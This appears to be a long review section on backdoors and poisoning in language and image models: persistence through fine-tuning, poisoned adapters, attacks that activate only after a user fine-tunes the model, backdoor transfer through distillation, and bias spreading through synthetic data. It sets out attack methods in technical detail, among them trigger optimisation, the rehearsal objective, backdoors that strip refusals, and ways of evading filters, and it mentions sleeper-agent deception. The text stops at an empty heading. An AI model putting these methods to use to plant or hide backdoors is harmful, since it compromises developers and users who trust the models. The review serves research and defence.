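Training on a different task can weaken a backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that reveals its system prompt when the input has a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 91.6%, compared with 91.7% for one built from a clean model, so a developer checking accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

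Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared four attacks on small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. They planted each backdoor in a sentiment task and then retrained all the weights in two rounds. The first used clean sentiment data. The second used programming and maths problems, with some clean sentiment data mixed in. These are the attack success rates for the Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters:

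| Attack | At release | After clean sentiment data | After code and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoning with rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger optimised to be easy to plant | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Edited weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trigger optimised to survive | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The backdoor from plain poisoning almost disappeared, so clean fine-tuning can be quite effective against a careless attacker. The attack that survived applies Kurita and colleagues' gradient argument to the trigger. The attacker searches for a string of tokens that makes the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task point in similar directions, so that training on the clean task reinforces the backdoor. The resulting trigger can be up to 15 tokens long, which a reader would probably notice more easily than a single word.

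Even this backdoor weakened when the second round contained no sentiment data. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, attack success fell to 67%, but accuracy on sentiment also fell, to 81%. Mixing clean sentiment data into that round raised accuracy to 88% and attack success to 100%. The attacker had tied the backdoor to the model's skill at sentiment, so training that preserved the skill also kept the backdoor working.

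Safety training can also fail to remove a backdoor. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues gave models deceptive behaviour with triggers such as a particular year. The behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on adversarial examples. The terminal-command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining also survived clean post-training.

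### Poisoned adapters

LoRA also lets attackers poison the added weights, which developers often share as a small separate file called an adapter. Others combine the adapter with their own copy of the foundation model, so a backdoor can come from the adapter even when the foundation model is clean. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that users often deploy them after little more than a quick check. The paper shows that poisoned training data can reliably put backdoors into adapters, despite their small size.

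*LoRATK* (2024) introduced a backdoor that an attacker can train once and merge into useful adapters built by other people. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that merging leaves both adapters intact because the backdoor adapter changes only the model's feed-forward layers and the task adapter changes only its attention layers. In that paper's test on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the merged backdoor cut the refusal rate on 99 harmful requests from 98–99% to 9–10%. A Llama model in the same test refused at most 2% of the requests to begin with, so its result is weak evidence of the backdoor's effect.

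*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes another way to put a backdoor into an existing adapter without its training data. Adapters for image generators can also carry backdoors. In *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), the attacker uploads an adapter with an attractive feature and a hidden backdoor to a sharing site.

### Faults that appear only after fine-tuning

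In the attacks described so far, fine-tuning was an obstacle for the attacker. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) used it as the trigger. Their models behave normally when downloaded but misbehave once a user fine-tunes them on harmless data, so a safety test on the downloaded model will not reveal the backdoor.

To build such a model, the attacker rehearses what the user will do. He copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on general instructions and answers, and measures how strongly the copy shows the bad behaviour. He then adjusts the original so that the next copy will show more of it, and repeats this many times. If θ stands for the original's weights and ft(θ) for the weights after the rehearsal, he minimises

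L_bad(ft(θ)) + λ · KL(θ, clean model)

L_bad is low when the fine-tuned copy misbehaves. The KL term, which uses the same measure as distillation, keeps the published model's outputs close to those of a clean model, and λ sets how much this term counts. Gloaguen and colleagues also add random noise to the model's weights during training so that the attack doesn't depend too closely on the particular fine-tuning they simulate.

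One test used a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters that had been prepared to lose its safeguards when fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, it complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, slightly less than the original model's 4.4%. After fine-tuning on four harmless datasets, it complied with 56% to 95%. Fine-tuning weakens safeguards even in clean models, but the original model reached only 11% to 43% on the same data. In another test, a compromised version of Microsoft's Phi-2 mentioned a fast-food brand in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on each of three datasets, it did so in 44% to 65% of answers. The figure was only 0.6% after fine-tuning on a fourth dataset, a general set of instructions and answers that taught the opposite behaviour.

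Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to the user's choices. Their own results for the brand attack on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters don't really support this:

| How the user fine-tunes | Medical questions | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setup (all weights, 2,000 steps) | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
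| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |

The attack survives longer training fairly well, but a different learning rate nearly eliminates it. LoRA, which helps an ordinary backdoor survive, mostly keeps this one dormant, probably because it changes the model less. Still, an attacker who publishes a model once doesn't need the attack to work on every user, and some users will happen to choose settings under which it works. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters because the rehearsals take a lot of computing power.

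### Models that leak the user's data

A tampered model can also expose the private data of whoever fine-tunes it. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered pretrained weights so that an attacker could later reconstruct individual examples from the fine-tuning data. The attack also matters for differentially private training, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. Developers often accept a weak formal guarantee because they expect real attacks to reveal much less than it allows, but an attack that uses a tampered model can come close to that limit. Another 2024 paper with the same main title poisoned image encoders and language models to make it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. If a hospital fine-tuned such a model on patient records, an attacker could learn that someone was a patient there.

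## When does a student model inherit its teacher's backdoor?

Fine-tuning a poisoned model starts from weights that already contain the backdoor. A distilled student has its own weights, so it can pick up a backdoor only from the teacher's outputs on the prompts the developer chooses. Usually, few of those prompts contain the trigger, in which case most backdoors don't transfer to the student.

De Muri and colleagues showed this with six backdoored versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had made. All six complied with harmful requests more often when a trigger was present. De Muri and colleagues distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a popular public collection of instructions. They then gave teachers and students the same 300 harmful requests. The table shows how often each model complied:

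| Type of trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several triggers | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several triggers together | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase giving the year | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A topic | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| A word at the end of the prompt | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

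The trigger did not raise the rate of harmful answers in three of the students, and in the others it raised the rate by at most 3 percentage points, or nine requests. Five of the teachers had fairly weak backdoors, so they had little to pass on. The sixth had a strong one, but its student complied only 2.0% of the time.

The words in these triggers appear in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. On the rest, the teacher behaves like an ordinary model, so a student that copies it perfectly learns ordinary behavior. A student of the poisoned review classifier would start with no special score for "teacup", and nothing in clean reviews would teach it one.

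The same thing happens with images. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four standard backdoors in image classifiers, using artificial triggers such as a pasted patch. The teachers gave the attacker's label to 96% or more of the triggered images. Students distilled from them on clean photographs gave it to less than 1%.

Lee and colleagues then built a trigger from something ordinary photographs already contain. They searched for a small patch of corner pixels that is nearly the same in many photographs, and relabelled those photographs in the teacher's training data. Any large set of clean photographs includes similar ones, so the student repeatedly sees the teacher give them the wrong label. The attacker can later paste the patch into any picture. With this trigger and a similar one based on an image's overall brightness patterns, students gave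 the attacker's label 95% to 99% of the time. The corner trigger lowered the teacher's accuracy by 3.6 points in one test, a drop that a careful developer might notice. *INK* (2023) had already reported that ordinary image backdoors mostly fail to survive distillation, while triggers made from natural image features survive.

### Words that are common alone and rare together

A single common word would be a poor trigger in text, because the teacher would misbehave so often that people would soon notice. De Muri and colleagues instead used a trigger of three words. Each is common in the prompts that the developer is likely to use, but all three rarely occur in the same prompt. The teacher misbehaves reliably only when all three are present, so its answers to ordinary prompts look normal. Each word on its own still makes the bad answer slightly more probable, and logit distillation trains the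 student to copy that small change.

The teacher picks up these small changes because the three words appear only in the poisoned examples in its training data. No training example shows that one of the words alone is harmless.

Suppose a teacher refuses to answer whenever a prompt contains all three words "kettle", "garden" and "receipt", and that it chooses only between a refusal and a normal answer. Without any of the words, the refusal's logit is 10 below the normal answer's, and each word raises it by 4. (These numbers are invented.)

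| Trigger words in the prompt | Refusal's logit minus normal answer's | Probability of refusal | Expected refusals in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 1 | −6 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 119 |
| 3 | +2 | 88% | 881 |

If 1,000 of the developer's prompts contain one of the trigger words and none contains two, the teacher will refuse only two or three of them. A student trained on the text of the teacher's answers will see too few refusals to connect them with the words. If the teacher always gives its most probable answer, there will be no refusals.

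When the student trains on logits, each of the 1,000 prompts shows the word's effect. The probability of refusal is tiny, but it is 54 times as high as it would be without the word. A student that learns to add 4 to the refusal logit for each word will refuse 88% of the time when all three appear, although no training prompt contained them together. Real networks don't add these effects so exactly, which may be one reason real students pick up only part of the backdoor.

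De Muri and colleagues tested this explanation. They removed from Alpaca every instruction that contained any of the three words, then restored those instructions in stages. The student's attack success rate rose as more instructions were restored. Most of the rise came from instructions with exactly one of the words, which far outnumber those with two or three.

In the main experiment, the teacher was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and the student a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The teacher complied with 99.0% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, and the student with 23.9%, compared with 1.9% when it was absent. The researchers repeated the test on other pairs of models and with a second backdoor, which made the model answer in French:

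| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, with trigger | Harmful answers, without | French answers, with trigger | French answers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The 63.3% for Qwen is the highest figure for harmful answers in the table, but also the most misleading, because that student complied with 45.3% of the requests without the trigger. Distillation had mostly destroyed its safeguards, and the trigger added only 18 points. The Mistral student had no working backdoor for harmful answers. The French backdoor transferred much more cleanly, perhaps because these models almost never answer an English request in French by accident.

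The attacker has to guess which prompts the developer will use. De Muri and colleagues consider this realistic, since developers tend to use the same few public collections, and they report that the backdoor often transfers even when the guess is wrong. The evidence is fairly weak for harmful answers. When the attacker chose his trigger words for Alpaca but the developer used ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations, the student complied with 7.8% of harmful requests with the trigger and 2.2% without it. A student distilled from a clean teacher on the same conversations complied with about 9% without any trigger. The attacker had trained his teacher to refuse firmly when the trigger was absent, so without the trigger his student was safer than the clean one, and adding the trigger only raised its compliance to roughly the clean student's level.

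However, attackers can prepare triggers for more than one collection. Doing so for Alpaca, ShareGPT and a collection of programming tasks raised attack success on ShareGPT to 59.9%. The French backdoor also worked better when attackers guessed the wrong collection, reaching 50.2% on the programming tasks with words chosen for Alpaca.

The developer's training settings matter about as much as the prompts. At five times the usual learning rate, the student's attack success rate rose from 23.9% to 78.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 60% to 38%, so a developer would probably reject that student. Training with LoRA at a high learning rate produced an attack success rate of 48.2% and lowered the score on the same test by only two points.

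### Training on logits and training on text

De Muri and colleagues used logits throughout. Mansurov and colleagues compared logits with text directly, using the same kind of trigger, made of frequent words. Their teachers refused to answer when the trigger was present. The developer's data consisted of 3,000 ordinary questions, and none of the answers came from the attacker's poisoned examples. These are the students' refusal rates:

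| Teacher and student | Trained on logits, with trigger | Trained on logits, without | Trained on text, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B to 1.7B | 69.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B to 0.6B | 19.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4B to 4B | 85.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4B to 2B | 56.5% | 6.0% | 0.0% |

As the kettle example predicts, three of the four students trained on logits picked up a strong backdoor, while those trained on text picked up almost none, even though the teacher and the questions were the same. Students the same size as the teacher picked up more of the backdoor than smaller ones.

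Some of what is hidden in a teacher can pass to a student through text alone, without logits. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on the questions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The students' average score on the test rose from 26.3% to 31.1%, and it made no difference whether they learned from logits or from text. For the smallest Qwen model, trained on text, the score rose from 26.3% to 31.3% when the teacher had been trained on the test questions, and did not rise when it hadn't.

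The researchers' explanation is that exam knowledge slightly changes a teacher's answers to all sorts of questions, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. The exam result is somewhat uncertain, since the smallest model answered just ten more questions correctly and most of the experiments consist of a single training run.

Mansurov and colleagues also tried three rare triggers, an invented word and two random numbers, which an ordinary set of questions would hardly ever contain. By De Muri and colleagues' account, almost nothing should have transferred. Students trained on text ignored the triggers, but those trained on logits responded to them. The larger Gemma student refused 42% to 46% of the time when one of these triggers was present, compared with 3% to 4% without it. The smallest Qwen student refused 7% to 11% of the time.

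The students may have learned to refuse whenever a prompt contained something odd. Testing them with other odd strings would have answered this, but Mansurov and colleagues didn't. The students also worded their refusals differently from the teacher. When the researchers counted only exact copies of the teacher's sentence, which the attacker had chosen, every student scored 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time. A test that looked only for that sentence would have flagged none of them.

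### When some of the prompts contain the trigger

The student can inherit the backdoor if the trigger appears in some of the developer's prompts. The attacker could supply prompts containing the trigger along with the teacher, or publish prompts that later end up in a public collection. He doesn't have to write any harmful answers, because the teacher will produce them.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, put a trigger into 2% of the prompts and compared several forms of distillation, with Llama 3.2 models of 3 billion parameters as both teacher and student. The attack success rate was 56.7% for students trained only on the teacher's text (sequence distillation) and 61.7% for students trained with ordinary logit distillation. Both had false trigger rates below 10%. A student can therefore inherit a backdoor from text alone if the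 teacher's answers show it, and logits gave a much smaller advantage here than in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment.

On-policy distillation, a newer method, did considerably more harm. The student writes the answers itself and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, so the student trains on the kind of text it produces. When 2% of prompts contained the trigger, the attack success rate was 89.2%, although the false trigger rate was also higher, at 15.8%, and varied a good deal between runs. In four pairs of models, triggers in 0.5% of prompts were enough for attack success rates of 32% to 72%.

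The student inherits the backdoor this way even though it never reads a harmful answer by the teacher. To test whether the teacher was reinforcing harmful answers that the student occasionally wrote by chance, Fu and colleagues deleted all the student's harmful answers before training on the rest. The backdoor still spread much as before.

The teacher's probabilities carry the signal. Let q_T(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to a token v when the trigger is present, and q_C(v) the probability when it is absent. The trigger's effect on that token is

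δ(v) = log( q_T(v) / q_C(v) )

Let p(v) be the student's own probability for v. Compared with training on the same prompt without the trigger, a step of training pushes the student's logit for v upward in proportion to

p(v) · (δ(v) − average δ)

where the average weights each token by p. Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry", and the student gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The teacher does the same without the trigger but reverses the two numbers with it. (These numbers are invented too.) Then δ is about +2.2 for "Sure" and −2.2 for "Sorry", and the average is −1.76. The push is 0.1 · (2.2 + 1.76), or about +0.4, for "Sure" and about −0.4 for "Sorry". The student moves toward the harmful answer even on an occasion when it wrote "Sorry".

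If the trigger made no difference to the teacher, δ would be zero for every token and the extra push would vanish. Fu and colleagues tested this by averaging the teacher's log-probabilities for the triggered and clean versions of each prompt and training the student on that average for both versions. The gap between the student's attack success rate and false trigger rate fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that the backdoor came from the teacher, since the training data still included all the triggered prompts.

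### Inherited or learned?

If the developer's data contains triggered prompts paired with the teacher's bad answers, a student might learn the backdoor from those examples, as it would from any poisoned dataset, rather than inherit it from the teacher. Most distillation studies don't test for this difference. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two.

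In one experiment, researchers gave teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families a backdoor that produces a fixed refusal when the prompt contains a rare two-letter string. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller model from the same family on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which (5%) contained the trigger. In one version, the trigger appeared at a random place in the prompt, and in the other it was always at the end.

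A high attack success rate doesn't show whether a model reacts to this particular string or to any odd pair of letters. So Sumit and colleagues also tested each model with six other two-letter strings and calculated its selectivity:

selectivity = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆) / 6

Selectivity is the refusal rate with the real trigger (A) minus the refusal rate with the other strings (C₁ to C₆). The Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of the time with the real trigger and 51% with a wrong string, a selectivity of 45 points. Their students refused 16% of the time with the real trigger and 19% with a wrong string, a selectivity of −3 points. A selectivity near zero can mean that the model ignores the trigger or that it reacts to every string, so the two rates are needed to tell which.

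For comparison, the researchers trained further students on the same 3,000 prompts without any teacher. These students got answers written by people, plus the fixed refusal on the 150 triggered prompts. The table gives selectivity in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

| Family and place of the trigger | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 45.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
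| Qwen, end | 0.5 | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama, random | 61.2 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama, end | 29.4 | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemma, random | 85.8 | 53.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma, end | 86.6 | 80.5 | 77.1 |

With a randomly placed trigger, every student was less selective than its teacher. The Qwen students were less selective because the backdoor didn't transfer to them. The Gemma students inherited it and refused 79% of the time when the input contained the real trigger, but they also refused more often than their teachers when it contained a wrong string (26% against 14%).

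When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Qwen and Llama students became more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teachers had refused almost every prompt that ended in any two stray letters. Their students still refused 95% of the time on the real trigger but only 44% on other letters. A developer who measured only attack success would have seen almost no difference between teacher and student.

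The last column of the table matters most because it shows that Llama and Gemma students learned the trigger at the end almost as well without a teacher as with one. The 150 poisoned examples were enough. The backdoored teacher wrote the refusals in the distilled students' data, but an attacker who wrote them himself would have got nearly the same result. This is ordinary data poisoning with refusals written by the teacher, so "inherited" is a poor word for it. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) likewise found that poisoned images can give a student a backdoor even when its teacher is clean.

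The students' backdoors also depended more on the trigger's position than their teachers' did. The Gemma teachers had learned the trigger at the end of prompts, but they also refused 44% to 89% of the time when it was in the middle. Their students refused 85% to 88% of the time when it was at the end and only 10% to 14% when it was in the middle. Students trained without a teacher showed the same pattern, so it must have come from the data. Someone who tested a Gemma student only with the trigger in the middle of a prompt could easily conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

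In other cases the teacher clearly mattered. Gemma students learned a randomly placed trigger far better with a teacher, and the Qwen student, the smallest at 0.5 billion parameters, learned the end-placed trigger only with a teacher. But even the Qwen result may not be inheritance in the usual sense. Sumit and colleagues trained other Qwen students on the teacher's text without its logits. These refused 62% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with about 10% for students without a teacher and 95% for fully distilled ones.

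The 150 triggered examples had the same refusal in both datasets, so the rise from 10% to 62% must have come from the 2,850 clean answers, which contained no sign of the backdoor. The researchers guess that a small model learns text from a related model more easily than text written by people, which leaves it more capacity for the few poisoned examples. If so, a clean teacher from the same model family might have helped the backdoor nearly as much, but nobody seems to have tested this.

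The number of triggered prompts also had to reach a threshold. For Qwen, 60 prompts had almost no effect, 150 gave the result in the table, and 300 added little. When Sumit and colleagues removed all triggered prompts, selectivity stayed within half a point of zero in every family. They read this as agreeing with De Muri and colleagues' finding that rare triggers don't transfer to students that never see them. But they counted only exact copies of the fixed refusal, the same measure that gave 0% for all of Mansurov and colleagues' students. It is still unclear whether rare triggers can transfer through logits alone.

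These experiments cover one string, one refusal and models of at most 4 billion parameters, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other cases. The comparison with a student that had no teacher is still worth copying, for researchers and for developers who want to know where a backdoor came from.

### Triggers that fool clean models

A student trained without a poisoned teacher is also a good test for older attacks, which adjusted the trigger to try to make the backdoor survive distillation. Ge and colleagues introduced this approach for images in 2021. The attacker trains a stand-in student alongside the teacher and keeps changing the trigger until it works on both. A trigger that works on the stand-in should also work on the real student after distillation.

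However, some patterns fool image classifiers in general, including models that nobody has tampered with, and the attacker may simply have found one of these. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, repeated the 2021 attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and found that the trigger fooled clean models 94% to 96% of the time. Students of the backdoored teacher gave the attacker's label 92% to 96% of the time, so the backdoor had added nothing to the trigger's effect.

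On larger pictures from 50 classes, the trigger fooled the students 54% to 62% of the time, compared with only about 1% for clean models, so the students had inherited a real backdoor. But the attack had cut the teacher's accuracy from 74% to 27%, and hardly anyone would choose to distil from such a teacher.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text classifiers in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*. With ordinary triggers, attack success fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students. With their adjusted triggers, it was 60% to nearly 100% in students across five tasks. They chose the triggers from words that occur only in texts with the attacker's label, such as words found only in positive reviews. Adding such words to a negative review can make even a clean classifier classify it as positive, and they report that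 their triggers still worked when the teacher had no backdoor. It is therefore hard to say how much of the success came from the teacher.

Wang and Zhao designed a backdoor to pass this test. Its trigger was a nearly invisible pattern that had almost no effect on clean models, and they added the backdoor to an already trained teacher by fine-tuning it very gently. After ordinary logit distillation on clean pictures, the students gave the attacker's label to pictures containing the pattern 93% to 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70% to 81% on the larger pictures. Clean models did so at most 6% of the time. The students' accuracy on normal pictures fell by less than one point.

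Here the teacher passes on a real backdoor, which is an exception to the rule that the developer's data must contain the trigger, or parts of it, for a student to inherit the backdoor. Wang and Zhao suggest that gentle fine-tuning ties the backdoor to features the teacher already uses for normal pictures. The teacher's outputs on clean pictures would then carry a faint trace of the backdoor, which the student copies.

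*Taught Well Learned Ill*, a paper from the same year, describes a backdoor that stays dormant in the teacher and becomes active only in the student, so a developer who tests the teacher finds nothing wrong. Wang and Zhao suspect that this attack, too, depends on a pattern that fools image classifiers in general. On their reading, the attacker trains the teacher to resist the pattern, but distillation doesn't pass that resistance on to the student. Instead of a backdoor, the student would then have the same weakness as any other classifier.

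## How does poison spread and grow through synthetic training data?

Students trained on a teacher's text rarely picked up a backdoor, because the teacher's answers seldom showed it. An attacker has an easier time if he wants the answers themselves to carry something, such as an advert, a phishing link, a slanted claim or insecure code. A developer who trains on those answers then trains on the poison directly. (Some traits also pass through data that shows no sign of them, but here a reader could find the poison in the text.)

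### From 25 adverts to a biased student

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who is one of many contractors writing example answers for a company's model. The attacker can add a few examples to the training data once and controls nothing else. The teacher, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The student, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks. The attacker wanted both models to advertise an invented company called Gibble.

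In the targeted version of the attack, the attacker added 25 examples, or 0.25% of the teacher's data, all from one of the student's tasks, which was summarising product reviews. The teacher then put an advert in 69.4% of its summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither model inserted adverts on other tasks, even similar ones such as summarising film reviews, and their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

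The attack may be harder than the 0.25% figure suggests. The teacher's tasks didn't overlap with the student's, so the 25 poisoned examples were apparently the only ones of their kind in the teacher's data. A company's teacher model would probably be harder to poison if its training data already included thousands of clean review summaries.

Chaudhari and colleagues tried six kinds of bias. The table gives results for a Gemma 2 teacher with 9 billion parameters and a Qwen2 student with 7 billion:

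| What the attacker wanted | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts in review summaries | 55.6% | 74.6% |
| A phishing link in review summaries | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Children's poems always set in the United States | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Meat dishes suggested in summaries of recipe reviews | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Password code with easily guessed random numbers | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Code that imports an unverified library | 58.0% | 77.0% |

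Clean models did these things at most 0.3% of the time. The poems and meat dishes are harmless stand-ins for political propaganda, which the researchers' employers didn't allow them to test. These stand-ins matter because they contain no fixed phrase that a filter could search for.

In the untargeted version, the attacker spread 50 poisoned examples over all the student's tasks. On those tasks the teacher advertised 69.2% of the time and the student 73.6%. The difference was far larger on tasks that neither model had trained on:

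| Teacher and student | Teacher, unseen tasks | Student, unseen tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B | 5.6% | 33.4% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B to Qwen2 7B | 4.4% | 44.8% | 10.2 |
| Qwen2 14B to Qwen2 7B | 1.6% | 38.0% | 23.8 |
| Qwen2 14B to Gemma 2 2B | 1.6% | 46.8% | 29.2 |

The ratio of 29.2 is high largely because its denominator is small, since 1.6% is only eight answers out of 500. The students' own rates vary much less and are a better guide to the danger.

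### Does distillation amplify the bias?

Chaudhari and colleagues say that poison spread over many tasks trains the teacher model to advertise on all the student's tasks, and that the student then generalises this behaviour to new ones. They also show that "Gibble" often ranks among the 64 most likely next tokens in a poisoned model's answers, and say that this explains the increase in adverts. But a student trained on text never receives those probabilities. When they trained students on logits, adverts rose by 4.2 points on the target task but fell from 36.6% to 32.8% on unseen tasks.

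A simpler explanation is that the student received far more poison than the teacher. In the untargeted attack, the teacher's training data contained 50 adverts in 10,000 examples. The teacher then advertised in about 69% of its answers to the student's prompts, so the student's training data contained roughly 3,460 adverts in 5,000 examples. With that much more poison, the student would probably advertise more widely whether or not distillation has any amplifying effect of its own.

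The two models also saw different clean examples. The teacher's training included 20 tasks without adverts, while all ten of the student's tasks had them. *Homeopathic Learning* gives evidence that this difference matters. It fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on 600 requests for bird names from a user with one particular name, all answered with outdated names. The model then answered that user's other questions like someone from the 19th century only 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, raised this to 71.9%, while answers to other users stayed modern. The clean examples had taught the model to link the old-fashioned style to the user's name. The teacher's 20 clean tasks may likewise have taught it that adverts belong only with certain kinds of prompt, while the student had no clean tasks to learn this from.

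Someone could separate these explanations by training a second copy of the teacher's original model on the student's data. If that copy also advertised on a third of unseen tasks, the amount of poison in the data would be enough to explain the result. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't run this test, so their experiments show that students can end up much more biased than their teachers, but not that distillation or small size is the cause.

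The rise on the target task, from 69.4% to 76.9%, needs a different explanation. It is smaller than the variation between runs, but it is probably real because the student scored higher than the teacher for every bias and every pair of models. One likely cause is that the models always wrote their most probable answer, so a student that has learned to advertise in 69% of answers to some kind of prompt may do so nearly every time. In one comparison, adverts rose by 10.2 points from teacher to student with this method, and by 4.6 and 8.0 points with two methods that choose words partly at random. This supports the idea but leaves part of the rise unexplained.

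Amplification can also help a defender. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) distil the difference between a suspect model and its original version into a small add-on, which makes a hidden preference for a brand or viewpoint strong enough to see in the generated text.

### What the filters missed

The attacker in these experiments had one language model write the adverts and another rate how biased they looked, and went back and forth until the ratings were low. Chaudhari and colleagues then ran five checks on the results:

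| Filter | What it looks for | Poisoned examples | Clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Unnatural text | 7.8 on average | 14.1 on average |
| Toxicity classifier | Hateful or offensive language | 0% flagged | 0% flagged |
| Regard | Negative attitudes toward groups of people | 32.9% negative | 61.4% negative |
| Honest | Hurtful phrases | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Language model as rater | Any bias, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Low scores | Much the same scores |

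A perplexity filter removes text with high scores, so this one would have removed clean examples before poisoned ones. However, the test favoured the attacker, because the same Gemma model wrote the adverts and measured their perplexity, and a model usually gives low perplexity to its own writing. Toxicity, Regard and Honest measure abuse and prejudice, so they are unlikely to flag a polite recommendation for a shop. The rater's failure is more worrying, because it was instructed to look for bias of any kind. But it wasn't told which bias to look for, and Chaudhari and colleagues accept that a rater with that information could find the adverts.

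All five tests used the examples the attacker wrote for the teacher. The student's developer has a different dataset, in which about 350 of 500 review summaries recommend the same unknown company. Counting brand names might expose that, but it wouldn't help with the poems or the meat dishes.

### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

The attacker in Chaudhari and colleagues' study had a large advantage because he could take his examples from the same tasks as the developer's prompts. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning without this advantage. They poisoned 2% of the training data of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, had the model answer ordinary prompts, and measured the infection rate, which is the share of generated samples that contain the poison.

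Ordinary poison hardly spread through synthetic data. In tests of five well-known backdoor attacks, each with three different aims, most attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present, but the infection rate never exceeded 0.45%. Poison without a trigger, such as a false value for a mathematical constant, spread only slightly more, with an infection rate of at most 1.1%.

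Liang and colleagues trace this to the prompts. A model poisoned to praise a certain politician won't do so when someone asks for help with algebra. The researchers searched public collections totaling about 4.3 million prompts and found that between 0.00% and 0.24% were relevant to the poison, depending on the collection and the poison.

The measures from the review-classifier example make this precise. Let q be the share of the developer's prompts that contain the trigger or touch on the poisoned subject, A the attack success rate on those prompts, and F the false trigger rate on the rest. Then

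infection rate = q · A + (1 − q) · F

If q is 0.24%, A is 100% and F is zero, the infection rate is 0.24%, or 24 samples in 10,000. The attacker can't raise this rate by poisoning the teacher more heavily, because A is already at its maximum. Liang and colleagues make the same point about poison rates as high as 40%.

The formula also reconciles the two studies. In Chaudhari and colleagues' targeted attack, review summaries were one of the student's ten tasks, so q was 10%. With A at 69.4%, about 6.9% of the student's data carried an advert, nearly 30 times the 0.24% above. In their untargeted attack, q was effectively 100%. An attacker who can guess the developer's tasks therefore needs no special technique. The attacker could also influence q if the compromised model writes the prompts as well, as it may when a server generates data for federated learning.

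### Poison hidden in ordinary answers

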